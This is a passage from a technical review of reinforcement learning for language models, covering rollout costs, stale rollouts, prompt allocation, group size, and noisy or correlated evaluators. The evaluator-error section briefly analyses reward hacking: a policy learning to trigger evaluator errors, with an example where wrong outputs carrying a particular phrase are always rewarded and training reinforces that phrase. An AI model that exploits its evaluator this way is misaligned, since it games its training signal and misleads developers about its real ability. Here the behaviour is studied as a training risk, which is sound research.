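Simulations of this simplified model agreed with the theory. In a small Transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring the bias brought the collapse back. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but developers cannot yet use the theory to determine a safe number of problems. Its predictions for individual Transformer runs were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

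Training on a small set avoids the general collapse but does not correct wrong answers. In a study by He and colleagues, a policy was trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. It became more certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other mathematics problems improved. A steady average can also conceal losses on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) of three models trained on their own majority votes. Average first-try accuracy stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they had failed before.

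## What fresh rollouts cost and what is lost by using fewer

Generating fresh rollouts usually takes longer than any other part of on-policy training. Developers can save time by generating fewer rollouts or training on slightly old ones, but most of these methods also change what the policy learns.

### Why generation is slow

A language model can process a finished text all at once, but it has to write a new one token by token, because each token depends on the ones before it. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 passes through the model, one after another. Extra GPUs let developers generate more rollouts at the same time, but they do much less to speed up a single long one.

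In synchronous training, the optimiser waits for every rollout in the batch, so the longest one determines how long the step takes. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 128 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout. Three-quarters of the rollouts were about 1,100 tokens or shorter, but the longest reached the limit. GPUs that had finished their short rollouts sat idle for most of the step.

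The share of training time spent on generation depends on the length of the outputs and the number of GPUs doing the work. Kim, Yang and colleagues (*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, 2026) measured one of the lowest shares. They limited outputs to 4,096 tokens and spread generation over 64 GPUs, so it took 106 seconds of a 248-second step, about as long as the update. Gholipour and colleagues copied the output lengths of traffic to a commercial AI service, then lengthened the outputs to resemble extended reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) timed training on one GPU, and Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, 2026) used four.

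| Source | Model and workload | Hardware | Time spent on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 14B, mathematics | 64 H200 GPUs | 43% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32B, production output lengths | 16 Ascend processors | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32B, lengthened outputs | 16 Ascend processors | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.5B, various batch sizes | 4 A40 GPUs | at least 50% |
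| Nguyen and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 1 GPU | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1.5B, mathematics | 1 GPU | 76% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, code | 32 H800 GPUs | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, tasks scored by a judge | 32 H800 GPUs | 71% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14B, mathematics | 32 H800 GPUs | 72% |

The shares for Nguyen and colleagues leave out evaluation, which they did not time separately. Gholipour and colleagues also cite other teams' measurements of 85% and, for workloads with long outputs, more than 90%.

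Evaluation adds less time. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, it took 5% of the step time for mathematics, where a program compared answers, and 13% for code, which had to run in an isolated environment. A judge model took 7%, but it had only half as many parameters as the policy. A larger judge, or one that reasons before scoring, would take longer. Evaluation also takes up a larger share of the step when developers speed up generation.

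Agents add waiting time because a rollout may pause while a test suite runs or a website responds. The model also has to process a context that grows with every turn. One slow tool can hold up a batch, as a long output can. Gholipour and colleagues describe these problems without measuring them, and point out that the usual remedy, scheduling rollouts by their predicted length in tokens, does not help when the delay comes from a tool.

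### Rollouts that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a zero-signal group, in which every rollout gets the same reward. Suppose that the evaluator makes no errors, the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the group has G independent rollouts. They all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a zero-signal group = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
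|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 4% |

At a success rate of 5%, two-thirds of the groups of eight rollouts produce no update, although they take as much work to generate and evaluate as the rest. Larger groups avoid most of this waste, but they do not reduce the average number of rollouts needed to find a correct solution. One group of 64 uses the same number of rollouts as eight groups of eight, and either option yields 3.2 correct solutions on average. The developer has to choose between comparing many attempts at one prompt and covering eight prompts, most of which will produce no update.

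The waste tends to increase as the policy masters its easier prompts. Kim and colleagues found that the average spread of rewards within a group fell steadily during GRPO training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates rollouts for extra prompts and discards the zero-signal groups, so every update uses only groups with some signal. But generating the discarded rollouts still takes time. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, DAPO generated three times as many rollouts per step as GRPO, and generation took 280 seconds instead of 106.

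### What more compute buys

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a policy improves as training continues. For comparison, they cite about 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset.

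The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the success rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the policy reaches 90% of its eventual gain at three times C_mid and 99% at about ten times C_mid, so the last part of the gain takes far more compute than the first.

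The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and used it to predict the results up to 100,000. The actual results stayed close to the prediction. This is good evidence that the curve can forecast a stable run with a fixed model and dataset. Developers can therefore estimate a method's ceiling without completing the full run, but only roughly, since three runs of the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

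Larger models, larger batches and longer outputs raised the performance ceiling, while different ways of averaging the loss or normalizing the advantages mostly affected how quickly the policy approached it. Raising the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a better final result, and larger batches also started more slowly. A developer who compares methods with short trials could therefore choose the one with the lower ceiling.

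Whether a change raises the ceiling or only speeds up training depends on the rest of the method, so a change that raises the ceiling of a weak method may only speed up a good one. In early trials of about 4,000 GPU-hours, the team raised the estimated ceiling by leaving zero-signal groups out of the loss, and again by permanently dropping prompts that the policy solved at least 90% of the time. They then combined their best choices into a method called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most of these runs approached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

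The ceiling also applies to the success rate on problems like those in training, as scored by the evaluator. With small batches, the success rate on held-out problems kept improving after progress on other mathematics benchmarks had stalled.

### Training on slightly old rollouts

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy, so neither group has to wait long for the other. But rollouts become stale, because the policy may be several updates ahead of the version that generated them by the time they reach the optimiser.

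The standard correction is an importance ratio. For each token,

ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that generated it.

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current policy gives it 30%, ρ is 1.5, so the token counts 1.5 times as much in the update. On average, this corrects for the old policy choosing the token less often than the current policy would.

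An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, so small differences compound. If every ratio in a 1,000-token rollout is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few rollouts can dominate the update. Most methods avoid this by correcting each token separately and limiting the ratio. This makes the update less noisy but the correction inexact, because it leaves out how much more or less likely the current policy is to reach the same prefix.

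Reweighting old rollouts with importance ratios cannot add behaviour that is missing from them. If the policy has just learned a new method or started making a new mistake, rollouts from before the change will rarely contain it, so the evaluator has little chance to reward or correct it.

Gao and colleagues argue that stale rollouts often reduce accuracy and that many developers avoid asynchronous training for this reason. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that a small delay does little harm. They compared PipelineRL with generating a large batch and then making several updates from it. PipelineRL sends new parameters to the generating GPUs even in the middle of a rollout, so one rollout can contain text from several versions of the policy. Both schemes approached about the same ceiling, but PipelineRL got there faster because fewer GPUs sat idle. Of the maximum delays they tried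 with PipelineRL, eight updates worked best.

Longer delays are less well understood. Gholipour and colleagues describe one method, VCPO, that remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. It adjusts the learning rate according to how many rollouts still carry useful weight after the correction. But most of the systems they reviewed were tested at only one maximum delay, so it is unclear how quickly quality declines as rollouts age, or whether agents tolerate the same delays as models that solve math problems.

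The ratios can be wrong even when the rollouts are fresh. Developers usually generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Once they had adopted the rest of ScaleRL, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

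Developers can also store and reuse rollouts. POPO, one of the methods Gholipour and colleagues reviewed, replaces zero-signal groups with stored groups that had mixed results. With about 30% as many rollouts, it matched methods that generate extra ones. Another method, Rollout Replay, improved a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.35 percentage points with the same number of fresh rollouts. It discards rollouts after ten steps and mixes the rest with new ones, so its gain does not show that old rollouts can replace fresh ones entirely.

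### Faster generation without old rollouts

Gao and colleagues reduced idle time while keeping every rollout on-policy. In most steps, their system starts 25% more prompts than it needs, and 25% more rollouts for each prompt, then keeps the ones that finish first. It saves the slow prompts for occasional steps that let every rollout finish. This made training a 14-billion-parameter model on code 1.48 times as fast. With further changes to how the stages share GPUs, training was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used training system.

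The method also affects which rollouts the policy learns from, although they describe it as changing only the order of the prompts. If the system starts ten attempts at a prompt and keeps the first eight to finish, it drops the two slowest, so the policy learns from a sample that favours short answers. Accuracy during training was nearly identical to that of ordinary synchronous training, which suggests that this bias did little harm on these tasks. It could matter more on problems where the correct solutions tend to be long.

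Speculative decoding avoids this bias. A faster model, or a record of earlier rollouts, proposes several tokens at once, and the policy checks them all in a single pass. The exact version accepts tokens by a rule that leaves the policy's output distribution unchanged, so the rollouts are as good for training as ordinary ones. Gholipour and colleagues report that one such system, TLT, made training 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast. The speedup shrinks when the policy changes quickly, because the policy then rejects more of the proposed tokens.

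Stopping rollouts early saves more tokens but can introduce evaluator errors. ESPO, another method in the survey, stops a rollout that looks likely to fail and scores it as a failure. It generated over 20% fewer tokens and reached 46.28% accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 42.4% when rollouts were stopped at random equally often, so choosing which rollouts to stop helped. But ESPO had a 2.7% rate of stopping rollouts that would have succeeded, and the training software scored each of these as a failure, creating a false negative. On-policy distillation can cut rollouts short more safely on some tasks because the teacher gives feedback on every token.

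Developers can also begin with a low limit on output length and raise it later. DeepScaleR's developers, cited by Gholipour and colleagues, raised the limit from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens in stages. They used about 3,800 GPU-hours and estimated that training at the full length throughout would have taken 70,000. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with longer outputs, which suggests that a low limit is best used only at the start.

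### Choosing which prompts get more rollouts

If the model almost always or almost never solves a prompt, most of that prompt's groups are zero-signal. Several methods therefore give more rollouts to prompts with a success rate near 50%. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%.

Nguyen and colleagues used this to decide how many rollouts each prompt should get. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the random noise a prompt adds to the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate, and shrinks as the prompt gets more rollouts. Their method, VIP, predicts each prompt's success rate from recent results on similar prompts, then divides a fixed number of rollouts among the prompts to minimise the total noise. In one version, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets roughly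 2.3 times as many rollouts as one with a 5% success rate. The calculations add about 1% to training time.

The experiments compared VIP with equal allocation for three models, two training algorithms and two budgets, averaging 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. On the 2024 AIME problems, average accuracy was higher with VIP in all 12 comparisons, by 0.8 to 7.0 percentage points. On the 2025 problems, it was higher in seven, the same in two and lower in three. Each set has only 30 problems, so the individual differences are imprecise, but the overall pattern favours VIP.

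Pilot-Commit, the method developed by Kim and colleagues, tests prompts instead of predicting their difficulty. In one setting, it generates 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts and keeps those with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%. It then generates 48 more rollouts for each of 128 selected prompts. The team counted how many rollouts each method needed to reach a target accuracy, usually the best that GRPO achieved:

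| Model | Rollouts per prompt | GRPO's rollouts relative to Pilot-Commit's | DAPO's rollouts relative to Pilot-Commit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 1.5× | 4.0× |
| 4B | 64 | 1.5× | never reached target |
| 8B | 64 | 1.5× | 2.6× |
| 14B | 64 | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| 1.5B | 16 | 1.0× | 2.3× |
| 4B | 16 | 1.4× | 3.3× |
| 8B | 16 | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 14B | 16 | 1.0× | never reached target |

With 16 rollouts per prompt, the pilot uses half of them, so there are fewer left to save. The choice of target also makes the ratios look large, because GRPO improves slowly near its best accuracy and an only slightly more accurate method can pass that level much sooner.

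VIGOR, a method from Jiang and colleagues, selects prompts in several rounds. It starts with two rollouts for every prompt, then keeps the half with the most varied rewards and gives each of those four more. It halves the remaining prompts twice more in the same way, adding eight rollouts each and then sixteen. The average is still eight rollouts per prompt, but half the prompts get only two and an eighth of them get 30. On mathematics, VIGOR brought a 3-billion-parameter model to the target accuracy with 2.3 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. On programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 1.49 times fewer to match GRPO's final result.

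The final scores were much closer than you would expect from these ratios. For the four models tested, VIGOR's average mathematics score was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than GRPO's. VIGOR fully solved 45.7% of the programming problems, compared with 44.0% for GRPO. Better allocation seems to save a lot of computation in reaching a given score but to add little to the final score.

These methods can neglect hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at most once in Pilot-Commit's 16 pilot rollouts, in which case the prompt is deferred until the next pass through the data. Yet Chen and colleagues' gains from training only on unsolved problems suggest that hard prompts may be where a policy has the most new behaviour to learn. Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy, which would not reveal whether the policy had lost rare solutions.

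Dropping easy prompts also has a drawback, because a developer who never returns to a prompt can't detect whether the policy has become worse at it. Pilot-Commit permanently removes a prompt when every pilot rollout is correct. In one experiment, this cut rollouts per step by 23% with almost no change in accuracy. But in a separate GRPO run, of the prompts the policy fully solved in its second pass through the data, it fully solved only 81.2% in the third.

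All three methods also treat varied rewards as a sign that the policy sometimes succeeds. If the evaluator makes random errors, rewards vary even on a prompt the policy never solves, and the methods may assign rollouts to it. Kim and colleagues describe noisy rewards as an open problem for their method.

### How many rollouts each prompt needs

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for the best group size at a given budget. They counted compute in rollouts:

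C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of prompts per step, n is the number of rollouts per prompt and M is the number of updates. With a budget of one million rollouts and 32 prompts per step, a developer could make about 3,900 updates with groups of 8, or only 61 with groups of 512. Large groups give a more reliable update, but the policy gets fewer chances to change.

One set of experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours and used groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts. Small groups did best at small compute budgets because they allowed more updates. As the budget grew, the best group size increased and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time before this training, it levelled off at about 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, which the model solved at most one time in 16, the best size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave a lower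 final success rate.

Hard problems need smaller groups, even though their correct solutions are rarer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because large groups use much of the budget on problems that remain unsolved, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where the policy has begun to succeed. The best group size also depends on the developer's goal. On hard problems, larger groups helped the policy find at least one correct solution in four attempts, while smaller groups helped it get all four right. On easy problems, the effects were reversed.

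Large groups of rollouts also seem to reduce interference, where an update that helps with one problem makes another worse. At the same total compute, training with groups of 8 left more problems almost completely unsolved than training with groups of 128, even among problems that were easy at the start. In theory, more updates would work better than larger groups if each problem had its own parameters.

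These numbers do not carry over directly to other training runs. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size levelled off at 256 because longer training led to overfitting. For two other models, results on easy problems stopped improving or got worse at a group size of 128. The budget is also measured in rollouts rather than hours. A developer with enough GPUs to generate a large group in parallel would spend far less time waiting for slow rollouts over 61 updates than over 3,900, so large groups may be more attractive in practice than these results suggest.

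Two other studies found that group size matters less. When Khatri and colleagues held the total number of rollouts per step constant and varied the group size from 8 to 32, the fitted curves hardly changed. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues measured the noise in the updates and found that most of it comes from differences among rollouts for the same prompt, not from which prompts are in the batch. The noise therefore depends roughly on the total number of rollouts, however the developer divides them among prompts.

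These studies may disagree less than they appear to. Khatri and colleagues tested a narrow range, and Bansal and colleagues measured noise in the updates, which would miss interference that builds up over a whole run. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range and compared final results. On easy problems, changing the group size altered the success rate by 9.2%, and changing the number of prompts altered it by 1.9%. On hard problems, the effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%. So the choice of group size is probably minor within the range of 8 to 32, but important for a developer with a large budget and problems that the policy can already solve some of the time.

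There is also a limit to how many rollouts are worth using in one update. Below the critical batch size, doubling the number of rollouts per update nearly halves the number of updates needed. Above it, extra rollouts save few updates, and most of the compute used to generate them is wasted. Bansal and colleagues found that reusing old rollouts raises the critical batch size substantially, which lets developers spread training over more GPUs. But in their model, the critical batch size rises because old rollouts make the updates noisier, so the increase does not mean that the policy learns more from each rollout.

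### Cost and learning are rarely measured together

A method can reduce the time or computing resources each rollout takes, or it can reduce the number of rollouts needed to reach a given accuracy. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, 50 reported only that execution was faster or used fewer resources, and 17 reported only that the policy needed less data or learned more from it. Only 12 measured both kinds of gain, and one did not quantify its gain. Figures for how efficiently the policy learned were most often missing for methods that reduce idle time or use hardware more efficiently, where 30 out of 32 gave none. Many of these methods change the rollouts, for example by making them older, so training may need more steps, which would offset the time saved on each step.

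Speedups also depend on the baseline. StreamRL, a system that separates generation from training, was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as veRL but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline that StreamRL's developers built. Multiplying the speedups of two methods does not reliably predict their combined speedup, because both may remove the same idle time. Researchers have measured the added benefit of combining methods for only two of the 21 pairs of the survey's seven method types.

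In Kim and colleagues' study of a 14-billion-parameter model, whether GRPO or DAPO was more efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in rollouts or hours. With 64 rollouts per prompt, GRPO reached the target accuracy after 4.10 million rollouts, DAPO after 4.92 million and Pilot-Commit after 2.15 million. DAPO used the most rollouts, but it generated more of them per step and needed only about 200 updates, compared with about 500 for GRPO. At the measured time per step, DAPO would take about 25 hours, GRPO 34 and Pilot-Commit 15. With fewer GPUs, generation would take up more of each step, and DAPO could be slower than GRPO.

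Evidence is scarcest for agents, whose rollouts can be especially resource-intensive. Of the 29 methods in the survey with a measured gain in learning efficiency, only six were tested on tasks where the model uses tools or interacts with an environment.

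## Whether more rollouts can make up for a poor evaluator

A developer with an unreliable evaluator can spend money on improving it or on generating more rollouts. More rollouts help if the errors are random and independent, because such errors tend to cancel out. They help much less if the same error affects many rollouts, and can do harm if the policy can learn to trigger the error.

### How many extra rollouts random errors require

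Each update uses a sample of rollouts to estimate which direction the policy should move. Random evaluator errors weaken the signal in that estimate but leave the sampling noise about the same. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard spread, so a typical advantage is about 1 in size however accurate the evaluator is. The errors shrink the gap, J/σ, between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs.

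Sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of rollouts. If the gap is half as large, the noise must also be half as large for the update to be equally precise, and that takes four times as many rollouts. More generally, the number of rollouts needed, relative to an error-free evaluator, is

q(1 − q) / (J² s(1 − s)),

where s is the policy's success rate and q is the share of rollouts that the evaluator accepts. If the policy succeeds half the time and the two error rates are equal, this reduces to 1/J². The developer then needs about twice as many rollouts at a J of 0.7, four times as many at 0.5 and 11 times as many at 0.3.

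This is a rough calculation from the formula for the gap, not a published result. It assumes large groups and that most of the noise comes from differences between rollouts that are unrelated to correctness, such as wording. It is compatible with the estimate by Rad and colleagues, which leaves out sampling noise, that training takes about twice as many updates at a J of 0.5. Doubling both the number of updates and the number of rollouts per update would move the policy equally far with the same accumulated noise, and would again take four times as many rollouts in total.

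Larger groups alone make each update more precise but not larger on average, so a developer who quadruples the group size without making more updates also has to raise the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser, partly does this automatically because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, including their noise.

When training penalizes moving away from the reference model, a poor evaluator lowers the policy's final success rate, and extra rollouts cannot make up the difference. The policy settles where the push from the rewards balances the penalty, and that push is weaker when J is lower. For example, suppose the reference model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the penalty stops training with an error-free evaluator at 90%. If both of the evaluator's error rates are 25% instead, Rad and colleagues' equation puts the stopping point at about 77%. Sampling a larger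 group of rollouts gives a more accurate estimate of the push but doesn't change the stopping point.

El Mansouri and colleagues likewise conclude in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lead training to a worse end point. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered their models' performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi's runs had a penalty of this kind and a fixed length, so they don't contradict "rate, not fate". The runs also left out GRPO's clipping rule, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

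### A hard prompt

The 1/J² rule greatly underestimates how many rollouts are needed for prompts the policy rarely solves. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, and the evaluator rewards every correct output and 5% of the wrong ones. J is 0.95, so by the rule about 11% more rollouts would be enough. But of 10,000 rollouts, the evaluator rewards 100 correct and 495 wrong, so only about one in six rewarded rollouts is correct.

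If the errors are random, the average update still favours correct answers. A correct rollout gets an average advantage of +3.98 and a wrong one −0.04, compared with +9.95 and −0.10 under an error-free evaluator. By the full formula, the developer needs about 6.3 times as many rollouts to get an update as precise as the error-free evaluator would give.

Individual groups are often misleading. With eight rollouts, 39% of groups contain at least one reward, compared with 8% if the evaluator made no errors. In four-fifths of that 39%, every rewarded rollout is wrong. Most of the additional updates therefore reinforce arbitrary wrong answers, and they cancel out only over many groups. The training log would still appear to show an improvement, because fewer groups would have zero signal.

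Now suppose that the 5% of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts all contain a particular phrase, and that it accepts them every time. The initial error rates and J are the same as before, but wrong outputs with the phrase get the same advantage as correct outputs, +3.98, and are five times as common. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of an update that mostly reinforces the phrase. They also make the exploit more likely to appear in a group, with the phrase occurring in 33% of groups of eight and 96% of groups of 64.

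### An experiment that varied both

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, directly tested whether more rollouts can make up for an inaccurate evaluator. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, and randomly flipped some of an exact checker's verdicts. They set the false-positive and false-negative rates to six values each, from 0 to 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model, for one pass through the data, and measured final accuracy with the unaltered checker.

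For the larger model, they summarised the results with this equation, where r is the number of rollouts per prompt:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565 FP + 0.577 FN − 0.936 FP² − 1.052 FN² − 1.978 (FP × FN) + 0.0344 log₂ r.

It accounts for about 78% of the variation in accuracy. Doubling the rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points, so going from 8 to 32 adds 6.9. The team concluded that extra compute has diminishing returns and cannot close the gap that evaluator errors create, so developers should improve the evaluator instead.

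The equation cannot support that conclusion because it has no term for the interaction between errors and rollouts. It adds 3.4 points per doubling of rollouts at every error rate, so it would predict the same gap between noisy and error-free training at 8 and 32 rollouts regardless of the data. In the individual results, errors did still reduce accuracy at 32 rollouts. But even under the favourable 1/J² rule, quadrupling the rollouts should offset only a J of about 0.5 or higher, and many settings had a lower J. The runs also included a small penalty for drifting from the reference model, so in theory they need not all reach the same accuracy.

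In an additional experiment, however, more rollouts did make up for a poor evaluator. Mitsuhashi and colleagues set the false-positive and false-negative rates equal and extended the range to between 4 and 64 rollouts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 64 rollouts and both error rates at 30% (J = 0.4) than with 4 rollouts and no errors. The same was true of the smaller model even with both rates at 40% (J = 0.2).

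The error-free runs in those comparisons are easy to match because they use only four rollouts per prompt. A developer who can run 64 would get more from them with an accurate evaluator. But the larger model's accuracy also levelled off in some runs with many rollouts and few errors. If noisy runs keep improving after error-free runs have levelled off, the gap narrows, which the equation cannot represent. The evidence suggests that extra rollouts can compensate for random errors, but that many are needed. It doesn't show whether improving the evaluator would cost less, because the team did not measure that cost.

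The equation's coefficients for the two error rates are so similar that the predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on their sum, 1 − J. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory. But the equation also predicts, oddly, that accuracy is highest when this sum is about 30%, roughly 8 points above the accuracy from error-free training. This is probably because actual accuracy changed little at moderate error rates and then fell steeply as J approached zero. A quadratic curve can follow such a fall only by bulging upward beforehand.

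### Are false positives or false negatives worse?

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also concluded that false negatives do more harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues found the opposite in their programming experiment, where accuracy at a J of 0.3 reached 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives.

The equations that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their two models do not agree with each other on this point. They give these changes in final accuracy, in percentage points, relative to error-free training:

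| Errors | 1.5B model | 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives only | +8.5 | −6.1 |
| 30% false negatives only | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 50% false positives only | +4.9 | −14.1 |
| 50% false negatives only | +2.6 | −9.7 |

In the larger model, false negatives are worse than false positives by at most 2.3 points, which is less than the effect of doubling the rollouts. In the smaller model, false positives are worse by at least 4 points. The equation used to predict the larger model's accuracy has its peak at 30% false positives and no false negatives, and the team inferred from this that any false negatives are harmful. But the same equation predicts that, without false positives, accuracy rises until the false-negative rate reaches about 27%.

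The policy's success rate may explain much of the disagreement. At a given J, the gap between correct and wrong outputs is larger when the rewards vary less. If the policy seldom succeeds, false negatives make rewards rarer and reduce their variation, while false positives add rewards to the many wrong outputs and increase it. If the policy usually succeeds, the effects are reversed. For a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' formula gives these gaps:

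| Success rate | 70% false positives only | 70% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 0.68 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.68 |

The accuracy of Rad and colleagues' policy began at 12.8% and never exceeded about 21%, so false positives should have been more harmful than false negatives, and they were. Without evaluator errors, the fitted accuracy of Mitsuhashi and colleagues' smaller model is 40% to 53%, and that of their larger model is 61% to 68%. False positives did more harm to the smaller model and false negatives did slightly more harm to the larger one, as the formula would suggest. The match is encouraging but weak, because average accuracy hides large differences between prompts and each setting was run only once.

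Mitsuhashi and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues in support of their view, but in the current version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say their experiment cannot settle the question. For each group, they made two random decisions, whether to turn every pass into a fail and whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one change is made, all the rewards become equal and the group produces no update. If both are made, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so it should not affect training.

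Their results are still a useful measure of chance variation. With 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, the best reward was 0.860. With the rates swapped, it was 0.886, although the two settings should be equivalent. Four of the other nine swapped pairs differed by about 2 points in the opposite direction, and the remaining five by 0.6 points or less. The tasks differ, but a 2-point asymmetry between single runs on GSM8K is not convincing evidence.

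Earlier research on other kinds of reinforcement learning also found that false positives do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped rewards for reaching a goal, and false positives slowed learning far more than false negatives did. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about rewards from vision-language models. One reason may be that agents in such tasks often have little success at first. These studies did not use GRPO, but false positives are probably also the greater concern for language models on hard prompts, even when the errors are random, and more so when the policy can learn to trigger them.

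### Errors shared by rollouts

The calculations for random errors assume that the evaluator's errors on different rollouts are independent. But rollouts for the same prompt often have answers in the same form, so a checker that cannot interpret one of them may fail on all of them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The intraclass correlation of the errors was 0.53, where 0 means that errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, and 1 means that the verifier judges either all the answers in a group correctly or all of them incorrectly.

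A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent observations:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.53, 8 rollouts are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. At the same correlation, 64 rollouts would be equivalent to only 1.86, and no number could exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.89. The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from close to zero for answers with units written as text to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

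Some of this correlation probably comes from differences in prompt difficulty. If a checker errs on 5% of rollouts for one prompt and 60% for another, its errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt. Xin did not separate this effect from that of shared answer forms. Xin also calculated the correlation from the checker's verdicts alone, without the human labels collected for another part of the study, and it is unclear how this could identify errors.

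The figure of 1.70 describes how precisely a group of eight rollouts measures the evaluator's average error, and the policy may still learn more from the group than it would from two rollouts. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so an error that raises or lowers all the rewards equally has no effect on the advantages. This is consistent with Plesner and colleagues' finding that inverting whole groups did less harm than inverting individual rollouts at the same rate.

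Shared errors do make some rollouts useless. If a checker rejects every correct answer to a problem because it cannot read the reference, neither a group of eight rollouts nor a group of 64 produces an update. Generating rollouts for other problems would be a better use of the money. In Xin's data, about 65% of groups had identical rewards, compared with roughly 10% if every prompt had the same success rate and the rollouts were independent. Differences in difficulty between prompts could also account for much of that excess. Xin did not train any models, and Gupta and Joshi list the combined effect of group size and correlated errors as an open question.

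### Errors shared by judges

Developers could also spend extra compute on evaluation by having several judges score each rollout. This works poorly if the judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families could judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

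On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of votes gives 2.18 for nine judges and a limit of about 2.6 however many similar judges are added. Five judges already provided 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified that judge after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

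People disagreed strongly on a third of the items in each set, so judges may share fewer errors on problems with clear answers. Kohli also did not use the panel to train a policy. Still, models from different companies evidently cannot be treated as independent evaluators, and nine verdicts per rollout may provide little more information than two or three.

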